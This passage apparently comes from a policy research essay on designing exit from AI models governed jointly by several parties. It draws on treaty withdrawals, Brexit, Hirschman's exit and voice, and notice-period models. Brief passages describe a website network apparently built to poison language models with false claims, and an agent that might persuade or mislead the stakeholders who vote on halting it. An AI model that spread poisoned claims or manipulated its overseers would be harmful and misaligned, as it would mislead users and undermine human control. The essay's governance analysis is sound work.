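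To estimate the cost of leaving, Schmidt looked at how often other states joined treaties to which the departing state already belonged. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because ratifications rise and fall for many reasons. Schmidt therefore compared the members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it:

effect = (members after − members before) − (outsiders after − outsiders before)

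Suppose members join an average of 1.5 such treaties before the exit and 0.5 after it, while outsiders go from 1.0 to 0.5. The effect is −1.0 − (−0.5) = −0.5, so the exit left the departing state with half a treaty fewer per member. In the real data, Schmidt used the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, and matched members with outsiders that had similar trade, power, political systems and past cooperation with the departing state.

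In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with that state than matched outsiders did. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The drop did not begin before the exit, which counts against the idea that relations had already broken down. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, even though withdrawals are public, so states seem to react more to being left themselves than to news that a partner is unreliable.

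The average penalty for leaving a treaty is modest, but some penalties may be larger. The UN's records omit states that stop complying without announcing it, and they include exits from treaties that hardly matter. Schmidt also found that exits from economic and security agreements reduced cooperation on other subjects, because the remaining members had lost more. If parties to a model behave similarly, a hospital group that left abruptly would face the consequences mainly in its later dealings with the regulator and the patients' association.

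The pattern is much the same for international organisations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe 488 exits since 1914, found mainly through news reports and including cases where an organisation suspended a state. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 average between three and four a year across all countries and organisations, with no upward trend.

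States were more likely to leave if their preferences had diverged from other members' or if their power was declining. Populism and nationalism did not predict exit in general, and neither did an organisation's authority over its members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that leaving is usually a last attempt to bargain for change, and about 90% of threats to leave are not carried out.

Leaving mainly damages a state's reputation. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that states that left were seen as politically riskier, lost some investor confidence and were less likely to be elected to the UN Security Council. Material losses from leaving economic organisations were small on average. Other states, or the same states at other times, could lose more, because governments tend to leave when they expect to lose little.

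Many states that leave later return. The 2026 brief puts the share at about half, while *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) puts it at 40%. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, twice, and rejoined in 2003 and 2023. The parties that govern an AI model should therefore plan for returns as well as exits.

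### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has since announced that it will leave UNESCO for a third time, effective 31 December 2026. It has also left the World Health Organization (WHO) and given its second notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. In January 2026 President Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that this list is less drastic than it sounds, because it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Most of the others on the list are UN bodies, forums, funds and programmes, and a few do not have states as members.

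Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger withdrew from the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025, after it had suspended them over military coups, and have formed their own alliance. Because of the threat from Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines.

It is too early to know whether these exits will change the long-term rate. The dataset on international organisations ends in 2022, and some recently announced exits may never take effect. During his first term, for example, Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, obtained better terms and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

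### Whether one exit leads to others

One state's withdrawal usually does not lead others to leave. Most withdrawals involve a single state with a single complaint about one organisation. When exits cluster, it is often because one government is leaving several organisations at once, as Canada did in the early 2010s to save money.

Powerful states are the exception. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that when one leaves an organisation, other members become more likely to leave, perhaps because they get less from it and have to pay more. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had done so by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Schmidt counted only first exits, partly because later ones may be reactions to the first.

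Several states may also leave at about the same time because they share a grievance. Whaling states that left the International Whaling Commission were reacting more to its restrictions on whaling than to each other. The five states leaving the landmine treaty all see Russia as a threat, so their nearly simultaneous exits are weak evidence that one exit prompted another.

When an exit goes badly, the remaining members can become less likely to leave. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, popular support for European integration rose in other member states, and the damage to British trade and investment discouraged them from following. Arias similarly expects few chains of withdrawals to follow the recent American exits, because public support for cooperation has mostly held up elsewhere (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*).

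When parties leave a jointly governed model one after another, the right response depends on whether the cause is contagion or a shared grievance. If the hospital group leaves and the regulator follows a week later, the same dangerous answer may have alarmed both. In that case, fixing the model might bring the regulator back, but persuading the hospital group to return would not.

### When an exit comes before an organisation's death

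The 2024 study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, and 136 of them died. An organisation counted as dead if it fell below three members, closed its headquarters or held no full meeting for ten years. The study compared the yearly risk of death in organisations that had just lost a member with the risk in those that had not, adjusting for size, region, purpose and the world wars.

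Their results are easier to judge as risk ratios, which follow from the published coefficients.

| Who left in the previous year | Risk of death compared with no such exit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 times |

The researchers conclude that an ordinary exit does not raise the risk of an organisation's death, but the range of their estimate is so wide that the data are also compatible with a large increase. The data show more clearly that death soon after an exit is rare, since only 13% of withdrawals were ever followed by the organisation's death.

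A founder's exit is more worrying, but it may result from problems the institution already has. The United States and Brazil, two founders of the International Tin Council, declined to join its renewed agreement in 1982. New technology had already reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the council were flooding the market. The council could not keep prices up and closed in 1990, and it might well have closed even if both states had stayed.

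Surprisingly, organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The estimated effect is so extreme (a coefficient of −37) that it probably reflects the absence of any deaths in the year after such an exit, so it is not a reliable measure of how much these exits help. Five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did eventually die. One was the International Bauxite Association, which could not manage without Australia, the source of 30% of the world's bauxite.

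An exit might still help, because the remaining members may agree more easily or finally reform. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the 1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. Organisations also survived longer when the departing state later returned, but this is partly true by definition, since a state cannot rejoin an organisation that no longer exists. In a second study, Schmidt found that an exit speeds up reform of the treaty that the state left but hinders agreement elsewhere.

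This evidence is weakest for small groups. The study excluded two organisations with five or fewer members, because one member's exit from a group that small can itself amount to the organisation's death. The medical model has three governing parties, all of them founders, and by the study's definition its arrangement would die if any one of them left. The reassuring average comes from organisations with enough members to absorb a loss, so it is a poor guide to three bodies that share one model.

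### Leaving the European Union and keeping its rules

Britain's exit from the EU is the best example of a party that left a rule-making body but kept the body's rules to avoid a gap in its own law. Britain had been a member for more than forty years, and EU law covered food labels, working hours, chemicals, aircraft safety and much else there. Much of that law depended on the European Communities Act 1972. If Parliament had simply repealed the Act, thousands of rules would have lapsed immediately.

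The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 therefore repealed the 1972 Act and turned the existing EU rules into British law. Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 but kept applying EU law until 11 p.m. on 31 December, when it switched to its own copy, known as retained EU law. A food label that was lawful in Manchester that evening was still lawful the next morning. In the terms of the medical model, Britain changed the authority behind the rules while keeping the disruption D low for most domestic questions.

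Copying could not preserve everything. British citizens lost their general right to live and work in France because that right depended on France's agreement, which no Act of the British Parliament could replace.

Many of the copied rules also referred to EU institutions that no longer had a role in Britain, just as the hospital group's exception referred to a deleted ban. Ministers received temporary powers to correct such references and made hundreds of regulations to do so. Rewording could not fix every fault. Britain copied the EU's chemicals law but lost access to the database of safety information it relied on, so companies had to register their chemicals again with a British regulator.

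When the EU later changed a rule, the British copy stayed as it was. Northern Ireland, however, still follows many EU rules on goods, including later amendments, to keep the land border with Ireland open. The UK therefore applies two versions of some rules, depending on the place.

In 2022 the British government introduced a bill to reverse the default that had kept EU law in force after Brexit. Most retained EU law would have expired at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep it. But nobody had a complete list of that law. The government's catalogue held about 2,400 items in June 2022 and roughly twice as many by the following spring. In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry and named about 600 items for repeal instead. The rest stayed in force and has been called assimilated law since January 2024.

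Automatic expiry is therefore risky unless the parties know exactly what will expire. Without a record of each rule's author, it would be safer to keep the rules and repeal them one by one.

The British example also suggests a way to keep the patients' association's ban after the association has withdrawn its consent. The regulator could adopt the same words as its own rule, as Parliament did with EU law. The ban would then rest on the regulator's authority, and the regulator could amend it. This works only if the regulator is entitled to make such a rule and wants to, and somebody has to ask it before the association's version lapses.

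Britain had four and a half years to prepare all this between the referendum and the switch, and it was still correcting the results afterwards.

### Exit from treaties that AI agents follow

Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states build AI agents that obey their instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. For example, a state could promise that its agents will not attack another country's power grid, and the agents would refuse an order to do it.

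Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how a treaty that AI agents apply should handle withdrawal. They discuss reservations, by which a state opts out of particular provisions, and amendments that only some parties accept. These could split a treaty into several versions, but they argue that this need not be a problem for the agents as long as each one knows which version applies to its own state. The same argument extends to withdrawal. If one state left, its agents would stop applying the treaty, and the other states' agents would continue to apply it.

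This is convincing if agents know the right version of the treaty, but that condition is hard to meet. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that agents would need frequent retraining or access to a database of the agreements in force. Even then, smaller models might revert to the old version unless the agent's software also removed the old treaty text from everything the agent reads.

Somebody could also feed the agents false information. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. An agent that searched the web to find out whether a treaty was still in force could mistake an invented withdrawal for a real one. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents rely only on authenticated records, which is sound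 advice for any jointly governed model.

An agent may also need to know whether states other than its own are still members of a treaty, as when the treaty forbids cyberattacks only between members. One state's exit then changes the instructions of every state's agents, including those of states that stayed.

The argument is hard to apply to the medical model, mainly because each state in this scheme has its own agents. When a state leaves, its agents leave with it, and each agent still has one set of rules to follow. The hospital group, the regulator and the patients' association, however, share a single model, so the hospital group has no separate version to take away unless the operators run one for its patients.

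Finke considers a more conventional treaty, in which China and the members of NATO limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. The treaty would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

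Finke bases the four-month notice period on the risk that a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member with a much longer notice period might still be bound when its rival was ready to train. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements with notice periods. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would omit the exit clause because of the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

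A stricter clause could require twelve months' notice, as the nuclear ban treaty does, and oblige the departing state to spend that time helping the others certify what limits on its AI would remain after it left. The others would then have time to respond and some evidence of what to expect. But a state that feared a rival four months away would have to wait eight months longer than under Finke's clause, and it might break the treaty instead. Finke assumes that little beyond reputation would hold the great powers to such an agreement, and warns that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. The stricter clause would suit a treaty with strong inspections and no serious rivals outside it.

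Finke's method, which sets the notice period by estimating how long a specific event takes, is more useful for a jointly governed model than the number it produced. For the medical model, that event is usually writing and testing replacement rules, which might take days or weeks. Copying the twelve months in Article 56 would keep an unwilling party bound for far longer than anyone needed.

### A state has months and a model has seconds

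Treaties survive most exits partly because people have time to adapt. Once a government gives notice, lawyers work out which duties remain and ministries draft replacements. Even after the exit takes effect, civil servants mostly follow the same domestic laws and habits. When they find a gap, they can ask another government what it intends to do, or put off the decision.

After a party exits, a model may behave differently at the next request. If it answers one patient a second, it gives 86,400 answers on the first day, before a committee could reasonably meet. It answers even where the rules have gaps. Maas and Olasunkanmi note the concern that an AI agent interpreting law might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They suggest that a treaty could set up a tribunal to settle unclear points, and even to rule on hypothetical cases in advance. Only the advance rulings would help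 with the first day's answers.

The low rate of exit from treaties, about one for every 130 ratifications, may not apply to AI systems governed by many parties either. Leaving a treaty takes diplomatic work, often a domestic political fight, and usually months of waiting. A party whose rules sit in a system prompt could leave with a single edit and return the next day.

An exit also affects different people in the two cases. A state that leaves a treaty mainly changes its own conduct, and the other members can go on as before, but when the hospital group leaves the medical model, the model changes for everyone who uses it, including patients who have never been to one of the group's hospitals.

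A notice period could give the parties to a model some of the time that states have, but it would help only if they used it. If the medical model ran under the old rules for twelve months and then switched to rules that nobody had tested, the disruption would still happen all at once, between one patient's question and the next.

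## Does the right to leave strengthen or weaken the parties' say?

A right to leave can affect a party's influence even if the party never uses it. The other parties may take a complaint more seriously when the party making it could leave. But a party with somewhere better to go has less reason to spend months arguing for improvements. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this conflict in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and most later work on it starts from that book.

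### How exit can weaken voice

Hirschman studied how firms, organisations and states recover from decline. Their customers or members can respond by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and pressing for change, which he called voice. *Listen Closely*, a Public Books essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, counts the British vote to leave the European Union as exit and the 1963 march on Washington for equal rights as voice.

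When customers exit, a firm learns from its lost sales that something is wrong, even if no customer explains what. But the firm needs time and money to fix the fault, and it would go bankrupt first if every customer left at once. Hirschman therefore thought that recovery depends on having both alert customers, who leave early and provide the warning, and inert ones, whose money keeps the firm going while it fixes the fault.

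Unfortunately, the alert customers are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly even though lorries were taking their freight. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers hardly worried the managers, and the shippers most likely to complain had already switched to the roads. He expected public schools to suffer similarly when the parents who care most about education can afford private ones.

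Suppose an organisation has ten members. Two of them each spend 10 hours a month pressing for improvements and the other eight spend one hour each, which makes 28 hours in all. If the two active members leave, the organisation loses 20% of its members but 71% of the effort to improve it.

The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers can safely ignore a complaint from somebody who has no alternative. Hirschman argued that voice works best when members can leave but don't do so at the first disappointment. He attributed this delay to loyalty. A loyal member puts off leaving in the hope that things will improve, and so has time and a motive to argue. Loyalty matters most when a good alternative is available, because members would otherwise switch to it immediately. Organisations can also abuse loyalty. If they demand a lot from people who join or punish people who leave,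 they keep members who would otherwise have gone and have little reason to listen to them.

### When exit strengthened voice

For most of its history, East Germany fitted the pessimistic side of this argument. Before the Berlin Wall closed the border in 1961, millions of people moved to West Germany, including many likely opponents of the government. The government later expelled some of its remaining critics to the West. But in 1989, mass flight and protest together brought the government down. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) reconsidered the theory in light of these events.

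After Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, tens of thousands of East Germans left across it. Their departure publicly showed that the government was losing control, and it alarmed many people who wanted to stay. At demonstrations in Leipzig, some people shouted "We want out" and others answered "We're staying here." Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean either that they were staying even though they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them.

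The Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack had already objected that these events contradicted the 1970 theory insofar as it treated exit and voice mainly as rivals. Hirschman called Pollack's articles the most stimulating contributions to the debate and accepted that exit and voice had interacted in more complex ways than most earlier studies had found. He also gave an example from Cuba of people using voice to obtain exit. After an 1880 law imposed certain duties on slave owners, many enslaved people won their freedom by bringing charges against owners who broke it, instead of running away.

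The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the relationship in 2003, using records of emigration and protest from East German counties. Protest rose with emigration up to a point, but was weaker where emigration was very high. They argue that people who leave show others how widespread the discontent is, but also take away friendships and contacts that those who stay need to organise. This is good evidence that exit can strengthen or weaken voice, depending on how many people leave. However, it comes from a single revolution, and the counties that lost the most people may have differed in other ways.

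Evidence also suggests that voice reduces exit. In 1980, the economist Richard Freeman found that American union members were less likely to quit than similar non-union workers on the same pay. Unions let workers complain through grievance procedures and bargaining, so the result fits Hirschman's theory well.

### Objections to the theory

*Review Article* (Barry, 1974) begins by discussing Hirschman's book as an example of "the 'in' book", then criticises its internal logic in detail. One common objection is that leaving and complaining are separate choices. A member can resign with an angry public letter, using both exit and voice, or stay silent and use neither. Hirschman expects loyal members to stay and speak up, but many people stay because they are busy or have given up. Critics also find loyalty too vague, because it can be used after the fact to explain almost any decision to stay.

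Another objection is that voice takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit. A member who spends a year improving the rules gains no more from them than one who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Hirschman later replied that people sometimes value taking part in public action for its own sake. This seems right for a demonstration in Leipzig but less convincing for a committee reviewing the wording of a drug list.

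As Public Books notes, Hirschman also assumed that firms and governments would heed voice. His own theory partly supports this assumption, but only for members who can leave, because the option to leave gives them some means of making managers listen.

### Exit as insurance against being outvoted

Even before an organisation exists, the right to leave can affect who will join. A weak state may benefit from the organisation's initial policies but fear that a majority will later change them at its expense. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that such states treat an exit clause as insurance.

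In their model, a majority can adopt a policy that takes an amount x from the weak members and adds it to its own gains. Let θ be what the weak members gain from the original policies and w what it costs them to leave without a legal right to do so. With neither a veto nor a right to leave, they will put up with the new policy as long as

θ − x ≥ −w

so the majority can take as much as θ + w. With a free right to leave, it can take only θ before they go. With a veto, it can take nothing. The table shows the results if the majority gains 10 from the original policies, θ is 6 and w is 4.

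| Protection for weak members | Amount the majority takes | Weak members end with | Majority ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −4 | 20 |
| Free exit | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Veto | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Weak members would refuse to join without protection, because they would end up worse off than if they had stayed out. The majority therefore has to offer them something, and it prefers to offer exit rather than a veto, because exit leaves it with 16 instead of 10. If the weak members wrote the terms, they would choose the veto. So a right to leave protects them from loss but does little to secure them a share of the gains. In practice they would probably get some share, since norms of fairness may restrain the majority, and it can't know exactly how much they will tolerate.

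Nobody leaves in the free-exit case, because the majority stops just short of the point at which the weak members would go. Exit clauses can therefore influence policy without anyone using them, and the low rate of exit from treaties is not evidence that the clauses have no effect. Refusing to include one may also suggest that the majority expects to exploit the others, since a majority with no such intention would lose nothing by letting them leave.

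The model changes if a party can gain by leaving while the others stay bound, as when one state abandons an arms limit that its rivals still observe. If this gain is at least as large as what the party loses by leaving, weak members don't need a formal right to leave, because the majority already has to treat them well enough to keep them.

To test the main prediction, Daßler and colleagues compared voting rules and exit clauses in the founding treaties of 264 international organisations.

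| How the organisation decides | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The pattern fits the insurance argument, since weighted votes usually favour powerful states and leave weak ones most exposed. It also held after adjusting for the organisation's subject and its members' power, among other things. After this adjustment, the estimated chance of an exit clause was almost 70% without a unanimity rule and about 40% with one. It was over 90% where members were most unequal in power and could outvote one another, and below 20% where they were equal and had to agree. The published version, *Insuring the Weak* (2024), concludes that vetoes and exit rights substitute for each other.

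Founders choose voting rules and exit clauses at the same time, so Daßler and colleagues do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses. Organisations whose founders voted differently in the UN General Assembly were also no more likely to have an exit clause, which fits the theory less well, because states that disagree more should worry more about being outvoted. Those votes are only a rough guide, though, to what states want from an organisation for grain or wine. And 39 organisations had an exit clause even though every member could block decisions, so insurance against being outvoted can't be the only reason for including one.

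Individual cases support the argument more directly. When the European Union had given up most national vetoes and was preparing to expand eastwards, the countries that wanted to join successfully demanded a right to leave. States must normally give a year's notice to leave the treaty of the International Criminal Court, but a state that has lost a vote on certain amendments may leave at once. This exception works almost purely as insurance against the majority changing the terms.

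### The price of giving everyone a veto

In the table, a veto looks much better than exit for the weak members, but the model has only one group of weak members. The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, gave every deputy a veto. Under this liberum veto ("free veto"), a single objection could end a session. The objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed, because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package. Historians usually date the first case to 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit. In 1688, a session broke up before the deputies had elected a speaker.

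About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, in most cases because of the veto. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session succeeded.

Part of the problem was the size of the lower house, which had about 170 deputies. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of objecting, the probability that a session survived would be 0.995¹⁷⁰, or about 43%. For a body of three members, it would be 98.5%. Real objections were not independent. Some deputies would object for a bribe, so foreign powers, including Russia and Prussia, could paralyse the state by bribing one of them.

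Many historians have blamed the veto for the decline that ended with Russia, Prussia and Austria dividing the country between 1772 and 1795. Others see it more as a symptom of that decline. The Sejm had sought unanimity for generations before 1652, and deputies had usually negotiated until the objectors gave way. Feuding magnates, an empty treasury and foreign armies would have troubled any parliament, and local assemblies took over some of the taxation and military recruitment when the Sejm failed. The veto also reassured regions and minorities that nobody could outvote them, the same purpose Daßler and colleagues attribute to exit clauses. There is strong evidence that the veto paralysed the Sejm, but it is much harder to show that the state would have survived without the veto.

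The Poles could avoid the veto by declaring a session a "confederation", which decided by majority. Such a session passed the constitution of 1791, which abolished the veto. Rousseau, whom a Polish noble had asked for advice, had earlier suggested keeping the veto for fundamental laws only. Under his proposal, a deputy who used it would later face a tribunal that had to either sentence him to death or honour him for life.

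Taking away a veto does not remove dissatisfaction, though. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024), in *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation*, found in twelve case studies that the power to block decisions affects how dissatisfied states challenge an institution. They suggest that reforms granting or denying this power can influence whether future challenges come from inside or outside the institution.

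### How one exit can empty an arrangement

A party that withdraws its own rules normally has much less power than a Polish deputy, because everybody else's rules stay in force. But it has as much power if its exit makes all the others leave too. A simple model shows when this happens. It resembles one that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 to explain why some crowds riot and others don't.

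Suppose each party stays only while the arrangement has some minimum number of members, counting itself. If n members remain at one step, then

n_next = the number of remaining parties whose minimum is n or less

and the calculation repeats until nobody else leaves.

Suppose six parties need an arrangement to have at least 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 members, respectively, in order to stay. All are content while all six are members. Then the party with a minimum of 0 leaves for its own reasons. Five remain, so the party that needs six leaves. That leaves four, which is too few for the party that needs five. The parties that need four, three and two then leave in turn, until no one is left.

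The outcome depends heavily on who leaves first.

| Minimum of the first party to leave | Members at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |

A collapse begins with the most demanding parties, which stay only if the group is large, and stops when it reaches parties that are content with a small group. Losing one of these less demanding parties therefore does the most damage. If the least demanding party leaves, which would otherwise have stayed even on its own, all the others leave too, whereas the most demanding party can leave without anyone following.

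Now suppose the minimums are 0, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. When the party with a minimum of 0 leaves, five members remain and nobody follows. The same is true whichever party leaves first, and the arrangement can survive any two exits. Yet the two groups have similar average minimums, 3.3 in the first and 2.8 in the second. Lowering a single party's minimum from 6 to 5 in the first group would have stopped the collapse after the first exit. A general impression of how committed the parties are is therefore a poor guide to whether an arrangement is stable.

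Asking the parties for their minimums may not help much either, because a party could exaggerate its own so that the others work harder to keep everyone in. If the party with a minimum of 0 knows the others' minimums, it can in effect threaten to end the whole arrangement by threatening to leave, which gives it something close to the liberum veto.

The model also counts every member equally, which is unrealistic because, among states, one exit rarely leads to others unless the state that leaves is powerful. Giving powerful parties more weight in the total could represent this. With only three parties, as in the medical model, each exit removes a third of the original members, so even modest minimums could cause a collapse.

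### Leaving and objecting in Resourced Authority

In the scheme by Chandra and colleagues, stakeholders contribute a special currency towards running or halting an AI agent. They don't model a stakeholder's exit, but their formula makes the precise effects of both exit and voice easy to calculate. The table uses their example of five supporters who give 4 each and one objector who gives 36, and shows what happens if one supporter becomes dissatisfied.

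| What the dissatisfied supporter does | Support for running | Support for halting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps supporting the agent | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Stops contributing | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| Gives its 4 to halting instead | 64 | 64 | 0 |

If the agent may continue as long as the difference is at least 20, it keeps running when one supporter leaves but stops when one changes sides, so voice is stronger than exit here. Exit still has a disproportionate effect in a small group, since losing a fifth of the supporters cuts their combined support by 36%. In a group of 100 equal supporters, one departure would cut it by only 2%.

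The scheme's payments also affect the choice between leaving and objecting. If the agent runs, everyone loses their contributions, including people who wanted to stop it. If it doesn't run, they get their contributions back. An objector who expects to lose therefore has a reason to keep its currency and say nothing, which is the usual problem of voice being costly. But the company that deploys the agent must also put up a bond, which it forfeits if an authorised run causes verified harm. The money goes to harmed stakeholders who had contributed towards halting. Someone who had stopped taking part would get nothing, however badly the agent had harmed them.

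Chandra and colleagues say a successful objection should lead to a pause and a review instead of an instant shutdown. This gives both sides a chance to argue about what went wrong. However, the agent might persuade or mislead the people who vote on it, and stakeholders have little say if the agent has shaped what they want. Chandra and colleagues regard this influence as the main unsolved problem.

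They expect the scheme to suit an agent with a clearly defined community, such as one that allocates power on a city's grid or runs experiments in a shared laboratory. It fits general-purpose chatbots poorly, partly because nobody can list everyone with a stake in them. Many people who depend on such a chatbot would therefore have neither a vote nor a formal membership to give up.

### Who can afford to leave

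A threat to leave is credible only if the party would be better off outside than under the change it opposes. The insurance model assumes that anyone with a legal right to leave can do so without loss. Daßler and colleagues acknowledge that if leaving still involves a loss, a majority could impose a loss of that size on a member before it left.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital group has its own medical model and would lose 1 by leaving the shared one, while the patients' association has no model and would lose 9. Both have the same legal right to leave, but a ruthless majority could push the hospital group down only to −1 and the association down to −9. An association that foresaw this would not join, but the example shows how little an equal right to leave can do for parties with unequal alternatives.

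The association may not be able to leave completely. Hirschman pointed out that parents who take their child out of a public school still have to live among the people it educates. Likewise, the association's members would probably go on using the medical model after it left, because their doctors use it. Its exit would also remove the ban on passing members' secrets to insurers. Leaving would therefore mostly harm the association's own members, so the other parties would have good reason to doubt a threat to leave.

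The regulator depends less on the right to leave than either of them does. If it has legal powers to inspect and fine the model's operators, it keeps those powers whether or not it belongs to the arrangement, so the other parties have to listen to it.

These positions can change. Daßler and colleagues warn that when power spreads among members, a clause that founders included to give weak states more say can start to lead members to leave. If good models became cheap enough for a patients' association to run, its threat to leave would be more believable, but it might also be less willing to argue.

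Dependent users can sometimes influence decisions by protesting. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users who protested got it back within days, although the company removed it again six months later. But such a group relies on someone else's willingness to listen. For the patients' association, a veto over changes to the few rules its members most need would probably be worth more than the right to withdraw all of them.

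## How can exit be designed so that behaviour stays predictable?

The parties to a shared model can agree on the terms of exit before anyone wants to leave, when none of them knows who will need those terms. They have seven main tools, each of which protects someone by shifting a burden to someone else.

| Design | Whom it protects | Who bears the cost | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Users and remaining parties | The departing party | Nobody prepares until the last week |
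| Lease | A party whose consent has gone stale | Every party that has to renew | A party forgets to renew and leaves by accident |
| Fallback rules | Users who would otherwise meet a gap | The parties, who must agree on them early | They go out of date |
| Frozen copy of departed rules | Users who relied on those rules | The departing party, which loses control of the wording | The copy stays the same while the facts change |
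| Testing the remaining rules | Users | The operators, and a party waiting to leave | The tests miss an affected subject |
| Supplying only net rules | Users and the departed party | The administrator who keeps the records | An old rule survives in a filter or memory |
| Letting unaffected work continue | People with jobs under way | The operators, who must trace each job's authority | A job runs on authority that has ended |

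### How much notice is worth giving

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the length of a notice period should depend on.

Suppose each day of notice costs h, because the party stays bound against its will. An exit with no preparation costs d, through wrong answers, gaps in the rules and confused users. Preparation reduces d at a speed set by τ. After τ days, 37% of the disruption remains, and after 2τ days, 14%. A notice period of T days then costs

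cost = hT + d × e^(−T/τ)

Another day of notice is worthwhile as long as it removes more disruption than it adds in waiting. The best length is

T = τ × ln(d ÷ (hτ))

or zero if hτ is at least d. With h = 1, d = 60 and τ = 10 days, it is about 18 days.

| Days of notice | Cost of waiting | Cost of disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| 18 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
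| 30 | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The parties don't need to set the notice period precisely, since any period between 10 and 30 days costs 33 or less, but they do need to avoid choosing a long one out of caution. With the same h and τ, 90 days would be the best choice only if an abrupt exit cost about 81,000 instead of 60. Slow preparation also does little to justify long notice. With h = 1 and d = 60, the best period is never longer than about 22 days, whatever the value of τ. If τ is 60 days or more, the party should leave at once, because little would get ready during weeks of waiting.

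The model assumes that work starts on the first day of the notice period. If everyone ignores the notice for the first 33 days, even the best period after that results in more total harm than an immediate exit. The model also adds a hospital group's frustration to a patient's injury as if they were the same kind of thing, which the parties might reasonably refuse to do.

Research on layoffs offers good measurements of the effects of notice. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) uses a Swedish rule that gives workers over 55 a longer notice period. The longer notice brought gains worth 1.2 months' earnings, because people could look for work while still employed, spent less time unemployed and found better-paid jobs. But productivity fell by about a third once workers knew they were leaving, and firms kept some jobs too long.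 The net gain was about 30% of a month's income.

Those figures are not about AI models, but the fall in productivity suggests a similar risk. A hospital group that has given notice may stop correcting its drug list, so its rules get worse while they are still in force. That increases h and shortens the best notice period.

Swedish firms can also pay severance instead of giving full notice, and parties to a model could do the same. Suppose staying costs the hospital group 10 a day instead of 1. Eighteen days of notice would cost it 180, while leaving at once would cost everyone else an extra 50 in disruption. If the group paid the others between 50 and 180 to leave at once, both sides would be better off. However, the patients who got the wrong answers might never receive the money, and a patients' association probably couldn't afford to pay to leave early. Cederlöf and colleagues also found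 that money did not replace the time to prepare, since each extra month of notice raised workers' later wages by 1.7% while severance had no effect on them.

It would be better to reduce d, the loss from an abrupt exit, before anyone gives notice. If the parties had already prepared well enough to lower d from 60 to 10, d would equal hτ and the best notice period would be zero.

### Rehearsing an exit

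One way to do that is to run the model regularly with each party's rules removed, while all the parties are still members. With three parties, only six combinations of departures leave at least one member, so the operators of the medical model could test them all. With twelve parties, testing the 12 single exits and 66 pairs is still manageable, but testing all 4,096 combinations of members would be excessive. The tests have to be repeated whenever somebody changes a rule or the provider changes the model, and this repetition may be the main expense.

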